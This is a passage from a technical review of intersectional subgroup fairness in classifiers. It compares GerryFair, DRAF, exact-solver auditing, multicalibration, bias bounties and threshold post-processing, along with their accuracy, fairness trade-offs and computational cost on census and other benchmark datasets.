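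| Data set | Worst cell (size × gap) | Groups defined by one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | All three methods similar | All three similar |
| Dutch census | All three similar | All three similar |
| Civil Comments | One-attribute penalty worse than the other two | DRAF slightly ahead of the worst-cell penalty at tight limits |
| Communities and Crime | DRAF ahead of the one-attribute penalty | DRAF ahead of both |

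On Adult, the one-attribute penalty did slightly better than the others on the test records, but all three were nearly equal on the training records, so Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how the records were split. They also made a sparse version of Adult by cutting its five smallest cells to between 46 and 60 people. DRAF did best there too, mainly when the fairness limits were tight.

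The baseline labelled GerryFair differs a good deal from the algorithm that Kearns and colleagues released. The official code handles only false positive and false negative rates, so Kim and colleagues wrote their own version for statistical parity. Their version has no Learner, Auditor or fictitious play. It adds the worst violation to the training loss, replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation and minimizes the total by gradient descent. It also covers far fewer subgroups, only the complete cells, where every attribute has a fixed value.

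The smaller class probably explains part of DRAF's lead on one-attribute groups. Kim and colleagues argue that subgroup fairness does not guarantee marginal fairness, using an example with two yes-or-no attributes and ten people in each of the four cells. The classifier gives positive labels to 90% of the people in the two cells where the first attribute is 0, and to 10% in the two where it is 1. The overall rate is 50%, so each cell has a violation of 1/4 × 0.4 = 0.1. The group whose first attribute is 0 makes up half the data, so its violation is 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

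The argument works only if the subgroups are complete cells. Kearns and colleagues use conjunctions and linear subgroups. Both classes include the group whose first attribute is 0, so their constraint would measure the 0.2 directly. The difference is extreme on Communities and Crime, where most cells are so small that a penalty on the worst one barely affects the rest of the data. The experiment does not show whether the original algorithm would also have performed worse than DRAF.

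Kim and colleagues also adapted DRAF to equalize both true positive and false positive rates, and compared it on the Adult dataset with FairICP, which Lai and Guan designed for the same goal. The last two columns show the average of the size-weighted gaps in the two rates.

| Method | Accuracy | Groups defined by one attribute | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 85.5% | 0.0940 | 0.0422 |
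| FairICP | 80.4% | 0.0238 | 0.0091 |
| Adapted DRAF | 80.4% | 0.0082 | 0.0030 |

At the same accuracy, DRAF's predictions were about a third as unfair as FairICP's. Both methods lost a lot of accuracy to reduce unfairness. About three quarters of the people in the Adult dataset have low incomes, so always predicting a low income is right about 75% of the time and treats all groups alike. The unconstrained model is about 10 percentage points more accurate than this, and the two fair models are about 5 points more accurate.

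DRAF's gains did not reach the smallest subgroups. Kim and colleagues sorted the cells into large, medium and small, and compared each cell's gap on held-out records under DRAF with its gap under an unconstrained model. Large cells consistently improved. Medium cells improved only if the minimum size was low enough to include them in training. For small cells, the change varied widely and was around zero or for the worse, even when the minimum size was low enough to include them in training.

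### Other ways to constrain training

Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020), in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, kept the fairness definition of Kearns and colleagues but solved the problem differently. They first list every conjunction that occurs in the data, then adjust a penalty weight for each by gradient steps. One version retrains a weighted classifier in every round. The other, which they call the plug-in method, estimates each person's probability of a positive true label once, then only works out how the current penalties change the best label for each combination of protected attributes. The finished classifier therefore needs a person's protected attributes to make a decision.

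Yang and colleagues compared the plug-in and retraining versions of their method with the 2018 approach, including its search for the worst subgroup and its fictitious play. They tested statistical parity on the Adult, German credit and Law School datasets. The trade-offs between error and fairness violation were roughly equivalent, but the new versions trained faster. Similar trade-offs are expected because all three methods target the same constraint and differ only in how they look for a solution. In a separate test on groups defined by one attribute, the plug-in version exceeded its fairness limit on test records more often than the retraining version. Yang and colleagues suggest that errors in the estimated probabilities caused this.

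They also prove that if a fairness measure uses the plain gap, without weighting it by group size, then parity across all complete cells guarantees parity for every broader group, because a broader group's rate is an average of its cells' rates. In the example with four cells, the gap is 40 points for every cell and also for the group made of two cells. The size-weighted violation doubles only because the group is twice as large.

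Foulds and colleagues took a different approach, differential fairness, which limits the logarithm of the ratio between any two subgroups' rates of a given decision. Rates of 1% and 2% are then as unequal as 40% and 80%, and a group of ten counts as much as a group of ten thousand. To get usable estimates for small groups, they add to every group a fixed number of imaginary people for each possible decision.

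Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, object that with many attributes the imaginary people largely determine the answer. Suppose a cell contains two real people, both rejected. Adding one imaginary person for each decision gives an estimated approval rate of 1/4, or 25%. Adding a tenth of a person for each gives 0.1/2.2, or about 4.5%. The estimated unfairness therefore depends on a number the analyst chose. An empty cell gets a rate of 50% either way, so it can never count as the worst-treated group.

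Molina and Loiseau instead ask how much a developer can learn about a fixed classifier's fairness across combinations of attributes by checking each attribute separately. They find that if the protected attributes are independent of one another in the population, and also among people who receive the same decision, the ratios between groups' rates of receiving that decision multiply exactly. For example, if white people are approved at 1.25 times the rate of black people, and men at 1.2 times the rate of women, then white men are approved at 1.5 times the rate of black women.

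The race and sex classifier from the beginning meets only the first condition. Race and sex are independent in the population, but everyone with a positive label is either a black man or a white woman, so among those people sex determines race. The ratios for the combinations therefore can't be inferred from the single-attribute ratios, which are all 1.

Molina and Loiseau say that both conditions almost never hold in practice, so they also prove a looser bound. It adds a term for how strongly the attributes depend on one another and allows exceptions for a small share of comparisons between groups. Cutting that share from 10% to 1% makes the extra term about three times as large. Marginal training may have been enough for Kearns and colleagues on Law School but not on Communities and Crime because the relation between single attributes and combinations depends on the data and the classifier.

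Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, give an example of disparities that remain under a narrow constraint. They trained models on the COMPAS data, records of American defendants used to study predictions of reoffending. Their penalty is the distance covariance between the predictions and the protected attributes, which is zero only when the two are independent and can treat age as a number. When they applied it only to the split between white and non-white defendants, the average predictions for those two groups moved together, but differences remained between men and women and among the non-white groups. Applying it to all the protected attributes jointly brought the averages close together for every combination of sex and ethnicity. Both versions used their own method, with the narrow one meant to mimic common practice, so the example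 does not compare their penalty with the subgroup algorithm of Kearns and colleagues.

### Tests on images and text

Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, tested a subgroup penalty on neural networks. The penalty is mutual information, which measures how much knowing a person's subgroup reduces uncertainty about the model's decision. On Adult, they used a two-layer network and eight subgroups based on race, sex and relationship status. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they trained ResNet18, a standard image model, to recognize smiles and hair colour. The CelebA subgroups combined sex with a label for whether the person looks chubby, and the network received only the image as input.

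In the hair-colour task, the strongest penalty reduced the mutual information by 96% and accuracy by 9.1%. Training estimates the penalty from small batches of examples, so each batch needs members of every subgroup. This is difficult on CelebA, where non-chubby women outnumber chubby women by hundreds to one, and would be impossible with the 1,180 occupied cells of Communities and Crime.

The penalty worked less well on Adult when the goal was equal true positive rates. Only about a quarter of the records have a positive label, so the method had less data to learn from, and the remaining gaps were largest for non-white subgroups. They still fell within 20 percentage points, the limit that Monnier and colleagues use for acceptable fairness. That standard is loose, because a group with 10% of the relevant data could differ from the overall rate by 20 points, which is a violation of 0.02, twice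 the gamma that the exact solver enforced on most of the census data.

They also compared their method with an earlier penalty that adds up the gaps between each subgroup's positive rate and the overall rate. This test used Adult with 20 subgroups of race and sex:

| Penalty strength (share of maximum) | Method | Accuracy | Sum of gaps | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 84.6% | 1.10 | 0.0283 |
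| 0.75 | MIFair | 82.7% | 0.541 | 0.012 |
| 0.75 | Earlier penalty | 67.6% | 0.086 | 0.035 |
| 0.9 | MIFair | 78.8% | 0.191 | 0.0045 |
| 0.9 | Earlier penalty | 60.2% | 0.081 | 0.0054 |

Each method does better on the measure it was designed to reduce. But at both of these strengths, the earlier method is less accurate than a classifier that always predicts a low income, and that classifier would also bring both unfairness measures to zero. The table is therefore weak evidence of how the two methods compare at settings a developer would use.

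There is little evidence on training language models under subgroup constraints. The Civil Comments test by Kim and colleagues trains a small classifier on a language model's output and leaves the language model unchanged. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) adjusts the decisions of closed models because outsiders cannot retrain the models. It also uses Civil Comments, with a subgroup for each combination of religions a comment mentions. It weights differences in false positive rates by subgroup size because few comments mention many religions.

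### Why the verdicts on the 2018 algorithm differ

| Comparison | Version of the 2018 algorithm | Subgroups tested | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Subgroup search with fictitious play | Conjunctions, positive rates | Roughly equal trade-off |
| Kim and colleagues | Gradient descent on the worst cell | Complete cells and one-attribute groups, positive rates | Equal on Adult and Dutch, behind on one-attribute groups in Communities and Crime |
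| Němeček and colleagues | GerryFair, 2,880 rounds | Conjunctions, false positive rates | Less reliable, and failed on Public Coverage |

The number of subgroups helps reconcile these results. Yang and colleagues reduced every protected attribute to two values and used few enough conjunctions to list in advance. On problems of that size, the heuristic search seems to work and the choice of algorithm hardly affects the result. Public Coverage has 56 million conjunctions, so a heuristic has far more chances to miss a violation. The weak result on Communities and Crime has a different cause, which is that the baseline was not designed to protect the broad groups on which it fell behind.

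The choice of fairness measure can also determine whether fairness training appears to help or harm. Monnier and colleagues succeeded in training one network on the Adult dataset to have equal accuracy across subgroups, but gaps in positive rates barely narrowed and gaps in true positive rates grew substantially.

The experimental results are more consistent on what fairness training can achieve. In each experiment, a constraint or penalty reduced the kind of unfairness it targeted. Němeček and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found that much of the improvement carried over to held-out records, at least for groups with enough members. Accuracy fell slightly under moderate limits and more as the limits tightened.

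None of these studies compares GerryFair, the exact solver and DRAF on the same data under the same definition of fairness. Němeček and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, since their search for unfairly treated subgroups handles large data sets much better than their training method does. A developer could use the exact search to find these subgroups, then train a neural network by gradient descent to correct the unfairness.

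## Auditing and correcting a model after training

A developer who has already trained or bought a model can audit it for badly treated subgroups and correct it without retraining. The audit only searches for the worst-treated subgroup, and the correction then changes the model's outputs. Most corrections are designed to meet a different criterion from the subgroup constraint, which makes them harder to compare with training under that constraint.

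### Running the auditor alone

Kearns and colleagues' auditing algorithm needs only each person's protected attributes, true label and decision, so it can audit decisions made by a neural network, a points-based scorecard or a committee. Auditing for statistical parity does not require the true labels.

The Algowatch Project's GerryFair code can run the auditor on its own. The auditor takes a finished classifier's predictions and searches for the linear subgroup with the largest violation in false positive or false negative rates. In principle, a user can also check statistical parity by setting every true label to negative, because every positive decision then counts as a false positive.

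An older version of the code, Seth Neel's *Rich Subgroup Fairness*, has a separate audit script. The user supplies the data and a second file that marks each column as unprotected, protected or the label. The script then audits a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour model. The second file limits which subgroups the audit can find, so if age is not marked as protected, the audit cannot return a subgroup defined by age.

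In 2016, before the work on subgroup fairness, Zhang and Neill proposed a "bias scan" to find badly treated subgroups that nobody had listed in advance. Kearns and colleagues call it the closest earlier work in theme, but criticize it for considering all possible subgroups, because some will look badly treated by chance and the search may return one of those. Zhang and Neill also designed their own measure of unfairness to suit their search technique, and did not offer a way to train a fairer model.

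### An exact solver against GerryFair's auditor

Because GerryFair's auditor searches by linear regression, it can miss the worst-treated subgroup. Němeček and colleagues tested it against their exact solver on the five California census data sets. They used five random samples of 50,000 people and treated each person's true label as the decision. This amounts to auditing a perfect classifier for statistical parity, so any violation reflects a difference between groups in the data. They limited each solver search to 10,000 seconds, just under three hours.

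For conjunctions, the solver finished and proved that it had found the worst-treated subgroup. For linear subgroups, the class that GerryFair uses, it ran out of time but consistently found notably larger violations than GerryFair did. It also usually found larger violations on the complete data sets, where it had a longer time limit.

Němeček and colleagues started the solver's linear search from GerryFair's answer where the solver could handle it numerically, and otherwise from a logistic regression. A search that starts from GerryFair's subgroup cannot end with a smaller violation, so the experiment is weak evidence about which method searches better from scratch. It does show that GerryFair's answers fell well short of the maximum.

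A "fair" result from GerryFair can be wrong. Suppose gamma is 0.01 and the largest violation GerryFair finds is 0.008, so the classifier passes. If the solver then finds a subgroup with a violation of 0.012, the classifier fails.

An exact solver can also prove that a classifier passes, which is practical for conjunctions on data sets like these. The solver did not finish for linear subgroups, so the true maximum may be larger than either method found.

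### Who is in the subgroup

Conjunctions are also much easier to read. On the Travel Time data, where the label concerns the length of people's commutes, the worst-treated conjunction that Němeček and colleagues report is white women. The linear subgroup for the same data is a rule with 18 weights, which begins and ends like this:

0.39x₁ + 0.49x₂ − 0.28x₃ + … − 0.93x₁₇ − 1.00x₁₈ ≥ −1.12

Each x is 1 if the person has a particular characteristic and 0 if not. No single characteristic decides membership. With the published weights, someone who has only characteristics 5 and 6 scores −1.23 and is outside the subgroup. Someone who also has characteristic 1 scores −0.84 and is inside. A developer can compute who belongs to the subgroup, but would struggle to explain it to a regulator or to the people in it.

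### Correcting predictions group by group

Most correction methods adjust predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. They compare the predictions for a group with its members' actual outcomes. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) defines the two main standards for any class of groups.

Multiaccuracy requires the average prediction in every group to be close to the share of its members with a positive label. The error is the gap between the two multiplied by the group's share of the data, as with gamma. For example, if the average prediction is 30% in a group where 40% of members have positive labels, and the group makes up 10% of the data, the error is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

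Multicalibration requires a model's predictions to be accurate on average within each group at each level of prediction. Among the members of a group for whom the model predicts a 30% chance of a positive label, about 30% should have one. Suppose a model predicts 30% for half of a group and 70% for the other half, but the true rate is 50% in both halves. The model satisfies multiaccuracy on this group because its average prediction is right, but it fails multicalibration because every prediction is off by 20 points.

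The original multicalibration algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues repeatedly finds an error and patches it:

1. Set aside labelled data that the model did not see in training.
2. Round the model's predictions to a fixed set of levels, such as ten.
3. Search for a group and a level at which the average prediction differs from the true rate by more than a chosen tolerance.
4. Shift the predictions of everyone in that group at that level by the difference.
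5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search finds no such error.

For multiaccuracy, the algorithm skips the rounding and shifts the predictions for a whole group at once. The user has to keep a list of the shifts and apply them in the same order to each new person's prediction. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) notes that the published pseudocode leaves out this step.

The loop is necessary because groups overlap, so a shift for women can create an error for people over 60. It ends because each shift makes the predictions more accurate. If a group makes up a share p of the data and its average prediction is off by d, shifting its predictions by d reduces the average squared error by p × d². For a 10-point error affecting 5% of the data, the reduction is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The average squared error is between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 2,000 shifts of that size, ignoring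 small rounding effects. These gains apply to the data that was set aside, and the corrected model can still do worse on new people if it has overfitted.

Step 3 repeats the auditor's search, using prediction errors instead of unequal rates, so a rich class of groups needs the same kind of heuristic that GerryFair uses.

### Bias bounties

Developers can also ask outsiders to find the errors. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) adapts the bug bounties that software companies pay to people who report security flaws. A participant submits a rule that picks out a group, together with a new model that makes fewer errors on that group. Both can be as complex as the participant likes, and nobody has to list the groups beforehand.

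The developer checks the submission on held-out data. Many people will test submissions against the same data, so the check uses statistical techniques that guard against overfitting. If the improvement is real, the system automatically switches to the new model for people in the group and keeps the existing model for everyone else.

Suppose the group is 5% of the population and the new model cuts its error rate from 30% to 20%. The overall error rate falls by 0.05 × 0.1, or half a percentage point. If the original model has an overall error rate of 25% and every accepted submission must lower that rate by at least half a point, the developer can accept at most 50. A developer who pays in proportion to the improvement can therefore work out the maximum total cost in advance.

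A new model for one group might do worse on people who also belong to a group for which an earlier submission had reduced the error. If so, the system goes back to using a previous version of the model for the earlier group. Once it has accepted an improvement for a group, later submissions cannot raise that group's error by much.

Requiring a better model screens out groups that are simply hard to predict, such as partly covered faces in face recognition. A parity audit flags any group whose rate is far from the overall rate, whereas a bounty pays only if someone can predict the group's outcomes better. There may therefore be no reward for finding a group with twice the average error rate.

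The method corrects only errors that show up in the developer's data. If the data contain few typical members of a group, or lack the features that best predict its outcomes, no submission can fix that. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest that if a group's error stays high after many people have tried to reduce it, the group may be worth collecting new data on. They ran a preliminary bounty in an undergraduate class at the University of Pennsylvania. Twitter's 2021 bounty for its image-cropping algorithm relied on written submissions and human judges instead.

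### How much correction helps

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two language and two image data sets. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each data set, including some combinations of attributes, such as black women, and left out groups smaller than 0.5% of the data. They measured the calibration error, roughly the average gap between predicted and actual rates, in the group where it was highest.

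On tabular data, uncorrected neural networks were already about as well calibrated in the worst group as corrected ones. The main exception was HMDA, a set of mortgage applications, where correction lowered the worst-group error by 0.03 to 0.07 for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. For the neural networks, correction also reduced accuracy by about 2 points, because the data held out for it could not be used for training.

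On MEPS, a survey of medical spending, the results depended heavily on the original model. Each cell lists the worst-group calibration error, then the accuracy.

| Original model | No correction | Original multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086, 86.4% | 0.104, 83.5% | 0.089, 86.4% |
| Random forest | 0.083, 86.3% | 0.104, 83.5% | 0.084, 86.2% |
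| Decision tree | 0.166, 85.0% | 0.104, 83.5% | 0.186, 83.8% |
| Support vector machine | 0.186, 85.7% | 0.104, 83.5% | 0.218, 84.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287, 71.4% | 0.104, 83.5% | 0.122, 83.1% |

Isotonic regression is an older method that ignores groups. It fits a curve that turns the model's scores into observed frequencies without changing their order.

Hansen and colleagues conclude that multicalibration helps poorly calibrated models, such as the last three in the table. But the corrected results are identical for every original model, probably because tuning chose the setting that reserves all the training data for the correction, which would leave nothing of the original model. The corrected models were barely more accurate than always predicting a negative label, which is right about 83% of the time because about 17% of the labels in MEPS are positive. On these data, the correction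 may have replaced each model with something close to a constant guess.

The evidence for correction is better on images and text, where there are more data. The original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. For a vision model on Camelyon17, a set of medical images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 with almost no loss of accuracy. For a network classifying Amazon reviews, it fell from 0.094 to 0.047, while accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%. Isotonic regression also helped in four of the six experiments. On the Civil Comments data, it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.032, while the group-based method reduced it to 0.043. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying simple methods like this first.

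*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a newer method designed at Meta, needs a list of protected features but no list of groups. It trains a series of decision trees on the features and the original model's prediction. A tree can split on both, for example to pick out women over 60 with predictions between 30% and 40%, so fitting the trees finds and corrects errors in such groups in one step. The method repeats this with the corrected predictions and stops when another round would increase the error on held-out data.

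They compared it with other methods on 11 data sets. The table gives the average reduction in a multicalibration error that measures the strongest statistical evidence of wrong predictions in any group.

| Method | Tested on many automatically generated groups | Tested on a short list of groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Another tree-based method | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
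| Original multicalibration algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

The original algorithm and the other tree-based method received the short list of groups as input. Both did much worse on groups outside the list, so correcting a few named groups did little to protect the rest. This matters because subgroup fairness is meant to cover combinations of attributes that nobody thought to name.

Meta now uses MCGrad in hundreds of models. In live tests, it outperformed Platt scaling, a simple calibration method that ignores groups, on 24 of 27 models. On another of Meta's platforms, it improved the log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, for 88.7% of 120 models. Correcting errors in groups therefore usually did not make overall predictions worse, but these results don't measure how much fairer the models became.

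Globus-Harris and Livni Navon studied the theory behind this approach. If each round can only add a function of a person's features to the prediction, the result is multiaccurate. If the added function can also depend on the range that the current prediction falls in, the result is multicalibrated after one final rounding. They do not show that the method needs less data than the standard approach, whose data requirement grows as 1/ε⁴ for an error of ε. Halving the error with the standard approach therefore takes about 16 times as much data, compared with eight times at the best possible rate for multicalibration, 1/ε³. Halving the error when estimating subgroup violations in a finished model takes about four times as much.

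### Correct predictions can still give unequal rates

Multicalibration and bounties remove errors within groups, while a parity constraint equalizes rates between groups, so a model can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if predictions for two groups are exactly right on average at every level, a classifier that gives a positive label to anyone with a prediction above 50% can still have different rates for the two groups.

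| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members with a prediction of 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Members with a prediction of 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Positive decisions | 70% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |

In group A, 21% of members are false positives (0.7 × 0.3) and 42% have a negative true label, so the false positive rate is 50%. In group B, 9% are false positives and 58% have a negative true label, so the rate is about 16%. Multicalibration requires no correction here, but the subgroup violation for false positive rates is 0.042, more than four times the limit when gamma is 0.01.

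If the developer has only these predictions to work with, the most accurate way to equalize the false positive rates exactly is to raise group B's rate to 50% by giving positive labels to 41% of the people in group B whom the model gives a 30% chance. This lowers accuracy in group B from 70% to 58.6%, and overall accuracy to 64.3%.

In the detection experiment by Němeček and colleagues, the classifier was always right, so a correction method would not change it. The parity audit still found subgroups with unequal positive rates.

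Globus-Harris and colleagues give two reasons why correcting errors need not reduce accuracy. The best possible model already satisfies the requirement, so moving towards it improves both fairness and accuracy. The corrected model can also grow more complex as groups are added, whereas constrained training is usually a search for the best compromise within a fixed class of models. They acknowledge that parity constraints can also improve accuracy when bias has distorted the training data but not the test data.

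Making predictions more accurate for a subgroup often makes approval rates more equal too. If a lender's model underestimates how many black women repay their loans, correcting the predictions will also bring their approval rate closer to the overall rate. But if black women are less likely to repay, perhaps because of earlier discrimination, more accurate predictions may widen the gap. A developer has to decide which kind of fairness is needed before choosing a method.

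### Comparisons with the same target

A fair comparison of constrained training with later correction has to give both the same target. Cruz and Hardt (2023) made such a comparison for error rates in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. Their correction sets a separate decision threshold for each group to minimize errors while keeping the differences between groups in both false positive and true positive rates within a set limit.

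Cruz and Hardt first removed two sources of bias from comparisons between the threshold method and its competitors. Earlier studies often required exact equality from the threshold method but allowed its competitors some slack, so they gave every method the same slack. The competing methods also started from different underlying models, and a method might look better only because its model made better predictions. To separate the two effects, they undid each trained model's fairness adjustment by choosing the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy with no constraint. This step, which they call unprocessing, showed how good the underlying predictions were.

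Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models, using four ordinary learning methods and several fairness methods, including the exponentiated gradient algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues. On each of the five main census data sets, they took the model with the best accuracy before any adjustment and varied its thresholds. The adjusted model matched or beat all 1,000 models trained on that data set at every level of disparity. An older theorem helps explain this result. It shows that if a model's predictions are close to the best possible, adjusting its thresholds is close to the best way to equalize error rates.

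Cruz and Hardt tested only two or four racial groups, with no combinations of attributes. Four groups need only a few thresholds, each estimated from many people. A dataset like Communities and Crime has too few records in each combination of attributes to estimate a threshold for every one. The method also requires each person's group as an input when making a decision. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where predictions may be further from the best possible.

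*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) reports a more mixed result. Constrained training sometimes gave higher accuracy, but in most cases it could not match the fairness of correction after training, especially with more than two possible labels. The paper attributes this to correction being a much easier optimization problem that can be solved exactly. Differences in the underlying models might explain some of constrained training's accuracy advantage, as Cruz and Hardt found in other comparisons.

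Yang and colleagues ran the closest test of correction for combinations of attributes. Their plug-in method, which corrects a model after training, roughly matched the 2018 algorithm under the same constraint. They also prove that the best fair classifier treats each complete combination of protected attributes separately, even when the groups overlap. But their error bound weights mistakes in the estimated probabilities in inverse proportion to a group's share of the data, so a group with 1% of the data multiplies them by about 100.

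*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that, for several parity constraints, the best correction depends on only one number per group, even when groups overlap. A person's threshold combines the numbers for the groups they belong to, so there is no need to fit a separate threshold for every cell. The numbers are easy to fit for a dozen groups, but the 56 million conjunctions in Public Coverage would require 56 million of them. Most would probably be zero, since the exact solver needed at most a few dozen conditions during training.

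None of these studies compares GerryFair with threshold adjustment or multicalibration on false positive rates across millions of subgroups. The evidence that correction after training can match constrained training comes from problems with few groups, or with few enough combinations to list.

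## Computational cost, counted and measured

Running time may settle the choice between constrained training and an audit after training when the evidence on accuracy and fairness does not. An audit searches for the worst-treated subgroup once, whereas constrained training repeats the search and refits the classifier many times.

### Counting oracle calls

An oracle call solves one cost-sensitive classification problem. An audit, as Kearns and colleagues set it up, takes two calls. One looks for the subgroup with the largest shortfall in false positives, the other for the subgroup with the largest excess, and the auditor keeps the larger violation. (For linear subgroups one call would do.)

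One round of GerryFair takes three calls, one for the Learner and two for the audit. Each call fits two linear regressions, one of them trivial.

These fits take little computation. Communities and Crime has 1,994 records and 18 protected attributes, so an Auditor fit needs on the order of 1,994 × 18², or about 650,000, multiplications. The Learner uses all 128 features, so its fit needs about 50 times as many, roughly 33 million. A modern processor core performs billions per second. The features stay the same from round to round and only the costs change, so a program can do the slowest part of the fitting once and reuse the result.

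The cost of a run therefore depends mainly on the number of rounds:

| Run | Rounds | Oracle calls |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting in AIF360 | 10 | 30 |
| Demonstration notebook | 50 | 150 |
| GerryFair as run by Němeček and colleagues | 2,880 | 8,640 |
| Communities and Crime, most error curves nearly flat | 8,000 | 24,000 |
| Adult, still not converged | about 180,000 | about 540,000 |

The figure of 8,000 rounds comes from the December 2018 version of the first paper by Kearns and colleagues. Another version gives 100,000 rounds, or 300,000 calls, for the same stage. The Adult run was the longest, although the data set had only 2,021 records.

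The notebook *demo gerryfair.ipynb* demonstrates the packaged version of the algorithm. It uses 50 rounds so that it finishes quickly, but its recommended minimum for real experiments is 1,000. It also lists four types of Learner and six values of gamma, the fairness limit, because seeing the trade-off between error and fairness requires training at several limits. Covering every pair takes 24 runs, or 1,200 rounds at the quick setting and 24,000 at the recommended minimum.

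The rounds must run one after another, because each player responds to everything the opponent has done so far. Extra processors can speed up each fit or let a developer train with several values of gamma at once, but they cannot split a single run of 8,000 rounds into parallel work.

### The algorithm with the stronger guarantee

Fictitious play has no useful bound on its number of rounds. The other algorithm, in which the Learner uses Follow the Perturbed Leader, does have one:

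T = 4 × √n × ln(2/δ) / ν⁴

Here n is the number of people, ν is the tolerance and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For the Communities and Crime dataset, with ν and δ both at 0.05, √n is about 44.7, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69 and ν⁴ is 0.00000625, which gives about 105 million rounds.

In every round, the Learner also has to draw m classifiers, and each draw is an oracle call. The paper sets

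m = c₀ × ln(2T/δ) × d × ln(n) × C² × T / (√n × (1 + C)² × ln(2/δ))

where d is the VC dimension of the subgroups, C = 1/ν is the cap on penalties and c₀ is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. With d = 19, C = 20 and c₀ set to 1, m is about 1.9 billion. Multiplying by the number of rounds gives about 2 × 10¹⁷ Learner calls. The Auditor needs only two calls per round, or about 210 million.

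At one millisecond per call, the Learner's calls would take about 6 million years. The draws within a round are independent, so 1.9 billion processors could make them simultaneously. The run would still take more than a day because the rounds must happen in sequence.

The formula may overstate m because it multiplies ln(2T/δ) by d × ln(n), whereas the lemmas behind it add the two terms. Adding them would cut m by a factor of about 19 and leave roughly 10¹⁶ Learner calls, which would still take more than 300,000 years at the same speed.

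A tolerance ν of 0.05 would not be useful on these data, because it allows violations of up to gamma + 0.055, more than twice the unconstrained classifier's 0.026. Both T and m grow as 1/ν⁴, so the number of calls grows as 1/ν⁸. Tightening the tolerance to 0.005 would multiply the number of calls by about 100 million.

"Polynomial time" describes how running time grows, so a polynomial-time algorithm can still need more computation than anyone could run. The counts come from a worst-case proof, and the algorithm might reach a good equilibrium much sooner. A developer could run it with a few samples per round and stop when the measured duality gap was small, but the theorem would give no bound on how long that takes. Kearns and colleagues instead ran fictitious play, which makes a single Learner call per round.

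### Timing an audit

Němeček and colleagues provide the most detailed timings. They ran their experiments on a computing cluster with 16 processor cores per run, using Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver.

They timed the exact search for the worst-treated conjunction on samples of 50,000 people from each of their five census data sets. With a limit of five minutes, the solver sometimes failed to find the best subgroup. With ten minutes, its results matched those under the main limit of 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours. On Income, which has only 1,229 conjunctions, the exact search was faster than GerryFair's heuristic.

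Two features of the problem keep this search short despite the millions of conjunctions. First, the solver decides only whether each attribute value belongs in the conjunction, so the number of yes-or-no unknowns depends on the attributes and not on the number of people. One more unknown sets the direction of the gap, so a single search covers both shortfalls and excesses. Second, the solver can merge people with identical protected attributes into one weighted record. With 12 yes-or-no attributes, a dataset of 50,000 or 5 million people would reduce to at most 4,096 records.

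Linear subgroups are harder because the solver needs a binary variable for every distinct record, to mark which side of the threshold it falls on. Merging identical records also helps less when attributes such as income take many values. Němeček and colleagues allowed 24 hours for this search on the full data sets, which had up to 378,817 people. After a few minutes, the solver had typically found a subgroup with about 98% of the violation it would end with, though a worse-treated subgroup may exist that it never found.

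In the median run, the exact search overtook GerryFair within minutes. On Employment, the largest data set, it took about 1.3 hours. An organization that audits a credit model once a year could easily spare that much time.

The same search would be far too slow inside fictitious play. At ten minutes per audit, auditing alone would take 20 days over 2,880 rounds. GerryFair therefore depends on a fast heuristic.

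Němeček and colleagues cite an estimate that software advances alone make solvers about 22% more efficient each year, which doubles their speed roughly every three and a half years. But each additional yes-or-no attribute triples the number of conjunctions. If the search time also tripled, as it might on the hardest data, these advances would let solvers handle one more attribute in the same time every five or six years.

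### Timing constrained training

Němeček and colleagues planned for each GerryFair run on 10,000 training records to last four hours. The runs often took almost twice as long, so a round could take nearly ten seconds.

That is much slower than the arithmetic requires. Even with 100 features, a regression on 10,000 records needs only about 100 million multiplications, which should take well under a second. Most of the time probably goes to other parts of the code, so the timing reflects the released software more than the algorithm. A faster implementation might complete many more rounds in four hours.

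The exact training method was limited to four hours per run and five minutes per search, so a run could include at most 48 full-length searches. If a search runs out of time without finding a violation, it remains unknown whether the classifier has one.

Training was feasible because the solver needed very few subgroup conditions. These are the average numbers it added:

| Data set | Possible conjunctions | Conditions added, conjunctions | Conditions added, linear subgroups |
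|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,229 | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Travel time | 47,339 | 5.0 | 10.7 |
| Mobility | 11,567,699 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| Employment | 18,381,599 | 22.5 | 15.9 |
| Public coverage | 56,008,799 | 9.9 | 13.9 |

The largest number in any run was 47. Subgroups overlap heavily, so a condition on one often limits the violations of many others. For example, the groups of white women over 55 and white women over 60 have most of their members in common.

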